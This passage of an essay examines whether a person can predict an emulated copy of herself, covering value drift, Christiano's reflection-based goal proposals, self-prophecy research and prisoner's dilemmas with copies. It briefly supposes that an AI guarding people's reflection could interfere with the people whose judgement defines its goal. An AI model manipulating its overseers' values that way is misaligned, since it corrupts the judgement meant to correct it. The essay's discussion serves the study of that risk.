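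In one of the studies, the illusion affected how much people would pay for a concert. They would pay an average of 129 dollars to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only 80 dollars to see, today, the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

The comparison is weakened because the people who remembered and the people who predicted were different people. If memory exaggerates change, the predictions could have been right. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this against an American survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. Those adults had changed about as much as Quoidbach's participants remembered changing. The survey used a different questionnaire, so the check is only approximate.

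The researchers asked many participants to fill in a questionnaire as they would in ten years, which creates a subtler problem. Suppose the lawyer scores 5 out of 7 for caution and knows she will change by a point, but is equally likely to move down to 4 or up to 6. Her best single guess is 5, so she appears to expect no change. The concert study avoids this problem, since someone who expects to lose interest in a band can offer less money.

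People also expect their changes to be improvements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Sarah Molouki and colleagues suggesting that this is why unwanted changes seem to people like a bigger break with who they are. The lawyer may predict that her copy will be more patient in a century, but it won't occur to her that the copy might stop caring whether clients tell the truth.

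### The arithmetic of value drift

Suppose the copy has a 1 percent chance each year of losing any particular commitment, such as never deceiving a client. The chance that the commitment survives is

0.99^100 = 0.37 after a century, and
0.99^1000 = 0.00004 after a thousand years.

At a risk of 1 percent a year, 37 percent of such commitments survive the first century and about 0.004 percent, or one in 23,000, survive a thousand years. The lawyer would hardly notice that risk in herself, and she would keep two thirds of her commitments over a working life of 40 years. Her copy could live through the thousand years in one year of her time. For a commitment to have an even chance of lasting that long, the engineers would have to reduce the yearly risk to about 0.07 percent.

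The calculation assumes that the risk never changes, that it is the same for every commitment, and that the copy never regains a commitment it has lost. Each of these assumptions is unlikely to be exactly true. The table shows the results of two other assumptions that start with the same average risk.

| Yearly risk of loss | Held after 100 years | Held after 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% for every commitment | 37% | 0.004% |
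| 0.1% for half of them, 1.9% for the rest | 53% | 18% |
| 1% for all, with a 1% yearly chance of regaining a lost one | 57% | 50% |

If some commitments are much sturdier than others, the fragile ones end early and those that remain last a long time. People can observe each other for only a few decades, so nobody knows which row best describes human minds, or whether the risk would rise in the third century for a reason no human has lived long enough to discover.

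A copy could try to prevent drift. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit a large estate and means to give the land to the peasants. He fears he will lose his ideals, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise not to revoke it even if he begs. A copy with access to its own settings might not need another person to hold it to its commitment. It could make the commitment impossible to change, but then it would be stuck with any mistake it had made.

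### Objections to centuries of reflection

Christiano proposed harsher conditions than anything in the copy's century for H, the modelled person whose conclusions would set a machine's goal. When he presented the idea online in 2012, one reader asked him to imagine being kidnapped and put in a box for the rest of his life to answer an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. He might become resentful, fall mentally ill after ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. An accurate emulation would do the same. The reader added that engineers couldn't just cut out the parts of the brain that cause resentment, and that entertainment might distract H or change its values.

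Christiano replied that the box was a poor comparison because H would have unlimited computing power. Early on, H would probably make itself an extremely pleasant place to work. It could also create a community of colleagues from emulations of itself or other people, or from people in simulated worlds like Earth.

The reader thought this created another problem. H might start innocently by making an attractive companion, and things could get worse. With every pleasure available and no deadline, H could put off the question forever. The Swedish lottery winners offer some reassurance, but H's situation is more like that of the woman with the electrode, whose case is not reassuring.

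H would also have to create its surroundings from scratch, so its early choices could influence all the later ones. The reader compared the effect on H's character to taking an untested psychedelic drug. Another commenter pointed out that H would have to keep its values steady while building the community meant to help it do so, and thought this far too hard for one person. Colleagues made from H's own brain might not help much, because they would tend to miss the same mistakes.

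Somebody must also decide how long to run the simulation, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks what human has good enough intuitions to do so. H's moral views might eventually settle down, or they might settle on something merely better than the nearby alternatives. A small error could matter a great deal, because a machine that pursues a slightly wrong goal as far as it can may produce a very different world from one that pursues the right goal.

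Christiano later preferred to rely on what real people conclude. In his newer version, an AI keeps people safe and protects their options while they think things over in the real world, then does what they decide. He expects this to be safer and easier to build than a hypothetical process. One reason he gives is that people in situations very unlike ours might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. Ideally, he would like nobody involved to be able to tell that they were helping to define a machine's goal. This greatly reduces the trouble with premise 3, since people living ordinary lives don't have to imagine being something else.

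But the AI can now interfere with the people whose judgement it depends on. To discourage this, Christiano suggests asking people at short intervals how much of value they have lost by becoming who they now are, and multiplying together the fractions that remain. An AI that replaced someone with an obedient robot would score almost zero for that hour, and no number of good hours could make up for it. But small losses also compound. If people lose one part in 100,000 every hour, 92 percent remains after a year but only 0.016 percent after a century, so the hourly losses would have to be far smaller than anyone could judge by introspection. Christiano thinks this way of combining the scores has many problems.

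Wei Dai asked how the AI would get a wise future person to advise people today, since that person would be busy with their own life. One could copy them and explain the situation, but the copy would know that it wasn't living in the real world. Christiano proposes asking people only what they want for their own future. He admits that this could fail if they realised that something in their past had gone wrong, because reporting it might mean they would never exist.

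### Wiser selves who disagree

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a problem that would remain even if H stayed sane and worked hard. He doubts that a person has only one ideal version, meaning a version with full information and plenty of time to think. This is a problem for the common view that what is good for people is whatever their ideal versions would want. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a descendant of his own mind with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose favourite world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe can explain its appeal only by saying that it is a bit like happiness. Carlsmith could choose a field of happy puppies instead, and he isn't sure that galaxy Joe would be right to call that a terrible mistake.

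He gives several reasons why ideal selves might disagree. The order in which people learn things can matter, even if they all learn everything in the end. Someone who meets a Stoic at 20 may read every later book differently from someone who meets her at 60. People's values also conflict, and more facts may not settle the conflict. If the lawyer cares about both loyalty and honesty, learning everything about a case won't tell her how to weigh one against the other. She also can't settle it by asking the ideal selves which of them reflected properly, because each may approve of the process that produced it, just as someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might approve of the brainwashing.

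Carlsmith thinks the ideal selves may still agree on a lot. For example, few would want to eat as many bricks as possible. The prediction in Christiano's torture example is probably reliable for the same reason. But there may be no single answer to predict when people use introspection to work out what they would conclude about a contested question after a thousand years.

### Running the copy for a while and looking

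Where introspection fails, the firm could test a copy in stages, starting with gentle conditions. It might run the first copy for an hour at normal speed, with a simulated body and a phone line to the lawyer's husband, then stop and check on it. If the copy is well, the firm could double the total running time at each stage, reaching about 120 years after 20 doublings. At each stage, the firm would have to predict only as far ahead as the copy had already lived, whereas the lawyer is trying to predict a century of contracts from an ordinary life. The engineers could also change one condition at a time, adding speed in one trial and solitude in another, so they could tell which caused any trouble.

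They could also test Carlsmith's worry by giving ten copies the same books in different orders and comparing their conclusions. If the copies disagree, the lawyer's forecast of what "she" would conclude can't be right for all of them.

Trials need many copies if the risk is small. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of losing a commitment is below 1 percent a year, the firm needs about 300 years of running time without a loss, because 0.99^300 is 0.049. It could run 300 copies for a year each, but this would show nothing about what happens after the first year. Running one copy for 300 years would provide evidence about later years, but not about how much copies vary.

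If the copies are conscious, the firm is experimenting on people. The lawyer agreed to the scan, but as Durham's Copy found, an original's consent may mean little to the copy. Deleting 300 copies at the end of a year might amount to killing 300 people. The firm could instead store them or let them live on, but a firm that wanted cheap contract work might not pay for either.

An exit that the copy can use at any time would make the trials more humane, but it would also limit what the firm could learn. If a copy leaves in its first bad week, the firm can't find out whether it would have adjusted, as Ellis and most of the locked-in patients in the survey seem to have done. To find out whether a copy recovers from its fortieth year alone, the firm has to keep one alone for more than forty years.

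## When the prediction affects the choice

Before the firm runs any copies, the partner asks the lawyer whether her copy would help hide a mistake from a client. She says it would refuse. Saying so may make her more likely to refuse, because helping would now mean going back on her word. Premise 5 assumes that her answer has no such effect.

### Predictions that help to make themselves true

In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman asked people whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and someone later asked them to do it. *Social Influence by Requesting Self-Prophecy* (Spangenberg and Greenwald, 1999) reports that 48 percent predicted they would agree and 31 percent did, compared with 4 percent of people who hadn't made a prediction. Making a prediction seems to have raised agreement by 27 points, which closed more than half of the 44-point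 gap between the forecast and what people did without predicting. Sherman called such errors self-erasing because the prediction itself brings behavior closer to the forecast.

Predicting can also make people less willing to do something. When a caller asked people without warning to sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone, 68 percent agreed. Of those who had first predicted what they would do, 44 percent expected to sing and 42 percent agreed to. The predictions closely matched the outcome, but many of those who refused would apparently have sung if they hadn't been asked to predict first. An accurate prediction is therefore not always a sign of self-knowledge.

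Sherman's experiments were small, with 91 people in the charity experiment and 52 in the singing one, and later results are mixed. For *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (1987), Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues telephoned students the evening before the 1984 presidential election. All 32 students they asked for a prediction said they would vote. According to official records, 87 percent of them did, compared with 62 percent of those who answered only questions about where and when to vote. The difference was barely statistically significant, and a similar experiment on registering to vote found no clear effect.

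Gerber, Orlich and Smith (2003), in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, repeated the voting experiment with a larger group that was more like the American electorate, and found no effect. J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States* adds that it made no difference whether people predicted, gave a reason for voting, or did both. There was also no effect among people who had voted often, sometimes or rarely in the past.

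Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) combined 116 tests in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* and found that such questions increased the behaviour asked about by an average of 0.24 standard deviations. If half of people would do something anyway, an effect of this size would raise the share to about 60 percent. The estimate fell to 0.15 after adjustment for studies that probably went unpublished because they showed no effect. Asking for predictions had more effect than asking about intentions. The effect was larger for easy, respectable behaviour and smaller when more time had passed since the question.

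The best-controlled studies are less encouraging. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) found an average effect of only 0.06 across 43 trials. In the six trials registered in advance, the estimate was −0.02, essentially zero. Many of the 43 trials used questionnaires about attitudes or habits, so they don't rule out an effect from self-prediction. But the lawyer shouldn't expect anything like the jump from 4 to 31 percent.

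The lawyer may also react against the question. In one study that Spangenberg and Greenwald describe, a university's fundraisers asked former students to predict whether they would donate. Asking didn't increase donations, and the former students seemed to have taken the question as an attempt to manipulate them. She could easily suspect her partner of trying to manipulate her too.

### Before or after the scan

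The copy remembers the lawyer's prediction only if she made it before the scan. Otherwise the copy is like the people Sherman never asked for a prediction. Suppose copies responded exactly as Sherman's volunteers did. Whether the originals predicted before or after the scan, 48 percent of them would predict that their copies would agree to collect money. If they predicted before the scan, 31 percent of the copies would agree, so the forecast would be 17 percentage points too high. If they predicted after it, only 4 percent would agree, and the forecast would be 44 points too high.

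So the firm should ask before the scan if it hopes that a prediction will strengthen the copy's resolve, but if it wants a copy unaffected by the prediction, it should ask afterwards and keep the answer to itself. The second approach makes premise 5 true, but it doesn't make the answer more accurate.

Suppose the partner asks the lawyer after the copy is made, and she tells him that she would never hide a mistake. A month later she gets the chance to hide one and refuses, partly because she remembers telling him so. She may take this as proof that she was right about her copy, but the copy never had that conversation and might choose differently.

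If the copy does remember the prediction, its influence will probably fade. Wood and colleagues found smaller effects after longer delays, and presumably the delay that matters is the one experienced by the person who made the prediction. If the firm runs the copy a thousand times faster, an eight-hour working day will last about eleven months for the copy, and its memory of the prediction may have faded by the end of the day.

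Emulation would also let the engineers measure the effect in one person. Psychologists have to compare a group who made predictions with a group who didn't, because the same person can't both make a prediction and not make one. The engineers could start many copies from the same saved state, ask half of them for a prediction, and put them all in the same situation. Any reliable difference between the two halves would come from being asked to predict.

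### Announcing a forecast to someone who wants to defy it

Suppose the copy finds out that the firm makes forecasts about it and resents this so much that it will do the opposite of any forecast it hears. The partner wants to tell it, correctly, whether it will work tonight. If he says it will work, it will go home, and if he says it will go home, it will work. Those are the only forecasts he can give, so he can't announce a correct one, however much he knows about the copy.

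An announced forecast is correct only if, after hearing it, the listener does what it predicts. Of the partner's two possible announcements, one is correct if the copy ignores forecasts, both are if it does whatever he predicts, and neither is if it does the opposite.

The philosopher Jenann Ismael shows that this has nothing to do with free will. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone enters the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Anyone who can write a simple program can build one. The box obeys the laws of physics, but no predictor who has to reveal the forecast to it can get it right. More data and faster computers don't help, because the box always receives the forecast before it acts.

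The neuroscientist Donald MacKay thought something similar was true of everyone, including people who don't mind being predicted. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he imagines a scientist who can read a person's brain completely and writes down a description of it. If the description is about breathing, the scientist can adjust it so that it stays accurate even though reading it quickens the person's breath. But if it covers the part of the brain that takes in the description, believing it changes that part and makes the description out of date. MacKay concluded that the person would be wrong to believe it, even though it was accurate for the scientist until the person read it.

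MacKay used this to argue that people's decisions are real even if their brains are machines. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, finds a fallacy in MacKay's reasoning about necessity and possibility, but thinks a more careful version succeeds. In any case, most forecasts are much less detailed than a description of a brain, so the lawyer can hear that she will have coffee tomorrow morning, believe it, and still have coffee.

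In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argues that a contrary person will defy a prediction only if proving the predictor wrong is worth more to them than the difference between their best and worst options. Suppose the copy would give up 200 dollars to go home rather than work, and would pay 50 dollars to embarrass the partner. The partner can safely tell the copy that it will go home. If the copy hardly cares whether it works or goes home, he should say nothing.

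Giving a probability doesn't necessarily help. Scriven points out that if the predictor says someone will choose an option r percent of the time, that person can choose it 100 − r percent of the time instead. This rule fails when r is 50, because 100 − r is also 50 and the forecast is correct. But a copy determined to defy a forecast of 50 percent can work every night instead.

### Why a secret forecast can still be right

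The partner can write down his forecast, seal it in an envelope and open it the next morning. The argument about the contrary copy depends on the copy learning the forecast in time to defy it, so it doesn't apply to a sealed forecast.

The firm could make an excellent secret forecast however contrary the copy was. The engineers save the copy's state and run it through the night once, with fixed inputs and fixed random numbers. Suppose it goes home at two in the morning. The partner writes this down and puts it in an envelope, and the engineers restart the copy from the saved state with the same inputs and random numbers. The copy may know about the envelope and badly want to prove him wrong, but it wanted this in the trial run too, so it will go home at two again. If the partner reads the forecast aloud, the copy receives an input that it didn't have in the trial run, and it may stay until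 three to prove him wrong.

The lawyer can't keep her own forecast secret from the copy so easily. Scriven notes that a contrary person doesn't need to hear a prediction if they know what the predictor knows and can work it out themselves. The copy has the lawyer's memories and her way of thinking. If she writes "it will go home" because that is her first instinct, the copy can notice the same instinct, guess what she wrote, and stay. She might foresee this and write "it will stay", but the copy might foresee that too and go home.

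Scriven thought that a contrary person was unpredictable in principle. The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson disagreed in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, pointing out that Scriven assumes both the predictor and the contrary person can finish their calculations. But each has to work out what the other will calculate, so each needs more time the more the other has, and there may be no amount of time that is enough for both. The prediction is right if only the predictor finishes, and it fails if only the contrary person does. On this view the lawyer and her copy are racing to finish, and a copy running a thousand times faster has a large advantage.

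A copy that can't work out the prediction can still choose by tossing a coin. Scriven recommends this because nobody can then have a better than one-in-two chance of predicting the choice. The randomness has to come from outside the simulation, though. If the engineers control the copy's random numbers, its coin will land the same way as in the trial run.

### A prisoner's dilemma with one's own copy

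Most copies won't want to defy their originals, but they may still have to guess what their originals are thinking. Suppose the lawyer and her copy play the prisoner's dilemma without being able to communicate. Each chooses to cooperate or defect, and each wants money for herself. Each gets 3 dollars if both cooperate and 1 dollar if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 5 dollars and the other gets nothing.

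As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the copy cooperates, the lawyer gets 5 dollars by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the copy defects, she gets 1 dollar by defecting and nothing by cooperating. But the copy can reason the same way, and then each gets 1 dollar.

The lawyer might object that she isn't playing against a stranger. Suppose that, whichever way she chooses, her copy makes the same choice with probability r. If she cooperates, she expects

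3 × r + 0 × (1 − r) = 3r.

If she defects, she expects

1 × r + 5 × (1 − r) = 5 − 4r.

Cooperating looks better when 3r is greater than 5 − 4r, or when r exceeds 5/7 (about 71 percent). If the copy matches her 90 percent of the time, she expects 2.70 dollars from cooperating and 1.40 from defecting.

The argument for using this calculation is that the lawyer's choice is evidence about her copy's. The payoffs come from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who compares the situation to arithmetic in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He imagines someone with a pile of sealed envelopes that contain other people's answers to 507 divided by 13. She is about to write 49, checks her work, and changes it to 39. The other answers don't change, but she now expects them to be 39 too. Similarly, if the lawyer's reasoning leads her to cooperate, she should expect the same reasoning to have led her copy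 to cooperate.

David Lewis gave the causal reply in 1979. He compared the dilemma to Newcomb's problem, in which you can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very good predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if he expected you to leave the open one. The contents are fixed by the time you choose, so taking both boxes gets you a thousand dollars more either way. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player takes the place of the predictor. The lawyer's choice is a sign of what her copy does but doesn't affect it. Cooperating costs her a dollar if the copy has defected and two if it has cooperated.

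A defender of the calculation can answer that people who cooperate with accurate copies get 3 dollars and people who defect get 1. Lewis later replied to the same complaint about Newcomb's problem that the money was never available to people like him. Likewise, the defector's copy had defected, so she could get only 1 dollar or nothing, and she took the dollar. Philosophers still disagree about what the lawyer should do, but she could accept either argument and still know what she and her copy will do.

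The causal reply no longer applies if she decides before the scan, because her decision then affects the copy, which wakes up having made it. If both of them would keep a resolution to cooperate, she gets 3 dollars by making one and 1 dollar by resolving to defect, so even Lewis's reasoning favours resolving to cooperate. The difficulty is that after the scan, each of them could gain by breaking the resolution.

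### Knowing oneself too well for the calculation

The formula is easy to misuse. Suppose the lawyer knows that she and her copy each cooperate nine times in ten, and that whatever tips one of them is independent of whatever tips the other. They will match 82 percent of the time, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she should cooperate because this is above 71 percent.

But r has to be the chance of a match whichever way she chooses, and here it isn't. If she cooperates, the copy matches her 90 percent of the time. If she defects, it matches her only 10 percent of the time, because it still cooperates nine times in ten. Her choice tells her nothing about the copy that she didn't already know. In general, if both cooperate independently with a known probability p, she expects 3p from cooperating and

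5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + p, whatever p is, so the two sides of the dispute now agree.

Her choice is evidence about the copy's choice only if she is unsure about p or something else links the two choices. The table shows what she should expect in four cases.

| What the lawyer knows | Copy cooperates if she does | Copy cooperates if she defects | Expected from cooperating | Expected from defecting |
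| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate 90% of the time, independently | 90% | 90% | $2.70 | $4.60 |
| They share a tendency, which could equally be anything from 0 to 100% | 67% | 33% | $2.00 | $2.33 |
| They share a tendency, which is either 5% or 95%, with equal probability | 90.5% | 9.5% | $2.72 | $1.38 |
| They are exact duplicates with the same inputs and random numbers | 100% | 0% | $3.00 | $1.00 |

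The second row uses the formula from Dawes's defence of false consensus. A single choice is too little evidence to reach the threshold of 5/7. In the third row, she knows that minds like hers almost always make the same choice but doesn't know which one, so seeing one choice removes most of her uncertainty.

The better the lawyer already knows how likely she is to cooperate, the less she learns about her copy by cooperating. Someone who had never thought about such games would learn more about her copy from her choice than someone who had played a hundred of them. The exact duplicates in the last row are an exception, because their choices would match even if both knew their tendencies perfectly.

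It also makes the copy's choice hard to predict by introspection. If the lawyer is persuaded by Hofstadter's argument, what she does depends on what she expects her copy to do, and she works that out by asking what she would do herself. "We would both cooperate" and "we would both defect" are both self-consistent predictions, and she may not be able to tell by introspection which is true until she has decided.

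### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

In 1983 Hofstadter tried the dilemma on twenty friends. He wrote to ask each for a single choice, which he would play against each of the other nineteen choices. *Scientific American* paid the winnings. Each friend would get 57 dollars if everyone cooperated and 19 if everyone defected. He told them not to consult anyone and described them all as about equally bright.

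He hoped they would see that they were all in the same position. If there was a rational answer, it would be the same for everyone, and everyone would prefer 57 dollars to 19. He calls people who reason this way, and who count on one another to do so, superrational. He didn't expect all twenty to reason this way, but he expected most of them to cooperate.

Fourteen players defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Several of the cooperators hadn't used Hofstadter's argument. One tossed a coin, one didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better about $3 earned by cooperating than about $10 earned by defecting. Hofstadter had also expected the wife in one married couple to cooperate and the husband to defect, but they did the reverse.

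Hofstadter's friend Scott Buresh made a much better forecast. As he went back and forth, he noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and he assumed that he was typical. He therefore expected six or seven people to cooperate, and he defected because defecting pays more against any fixed number of cooperators. Both men used their own minds to predict other people's choices, but Hofstadter relied on the conclusion he thought reason required, while Buresh relied on how undecided he felt. Buresh's single guess may have been lucky, but it fits the earlier evidence that people who answer by weighing reasons can mispredict what they would do.

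Hofstadter could also have forecast the result from the early replies. When about a third of his friends had telephoned, five had defected and two had cooperated. The same proportions among twenty people would give about 14 defectors and 6 cooperators.

Hofstadter's result shows that being clever and facing the same problem isn't enough to make people reason alike. It doesn't show that the lawyer's copy would choose differently from her, because a copy has much more in common with its original than his friends had with him or with one another. But if she expects the copy to cooperate because cooperating is the only sensible thing to do, she is making Hofstadter's mistake about herself as well as about the copy.

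### When many copies have to guess about each other

Small doubts matter more in larger groups. Hofstadter describes a puzzle invented by one of the defectors, the mathematician Bob Wolf. Twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing.

Suppose all twenty are copies of the lawyer, and each thinks that any other copy will press with probability q, independently of the rest. Holding back is then worth 1,000 × (1 − q)^19 dollars on average. At q = 0.05 that is 377 dollars, so she should hold back. At q = 0.12 it is 88 dollars, so she should press. A slight loss of confidence is therefore enough to change what she should do, and each copy knows that the others are just as prone to it. If she notices herself wavering, she has reason to think they are wavering too, which makes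 her waver more. Hofstadter calls this reverberant doubt.

Copies can fail because they reason alike. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, a rich man offers a billion dollars to whichever of twenty people sends him a telegram, but only if exactly one of them does. Twenty copies who all reason their way to the same action get nothing, because either all of them send one or none do. Their best plan is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on 1, which gives a 38 percent chance that exactly one arrives. No copy can then predict what she will do until she has rolled, and the plan works only if those who roll another number don't send a telegram anyway.

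### Playing against one's own past choices

Nobody can play against a copy yet, but people can play against their past selves. In 2013 the economists Daniel Fragiadakis, Daniel Knoepfle and Muriel Niederle reported experiments with guessing games, in which a player tries to choose a number close to a target that depends on the opponent's number. Participants first played against random opponents. The researchers then asked them either to repeat their earlier choices or to give the best response to those choices.

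To repeat a choice, a person must remember it or work out again how she made it. To give the best response to it, she must also calculate what would beat it. Some participants could repeat their choices but couldn't respond to them well. The researchers suggest that these participants follow rules of thumb that ignore the opponent, such as always choosing a number in the middle of the range. The standard models of strategic thinking explained the choices of about two thirds of the participants who could respond well, but a smaller share of those who could only repeat their choices.

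If the lawyer can reproduce her old choices, she can probably predict a copy that faces the same game in the same frame of mind. But her past self is an easier opponent than her copy, because it has already chosen and didn't know she would play against it. Suppose each player's target is half the other's number, and the lawyer used to choose 60. Her best response to her past self is 30. If her copy knows it is playing against her, it can also remember choosing 60 and respond with 30, in which case she should have chosen 15.
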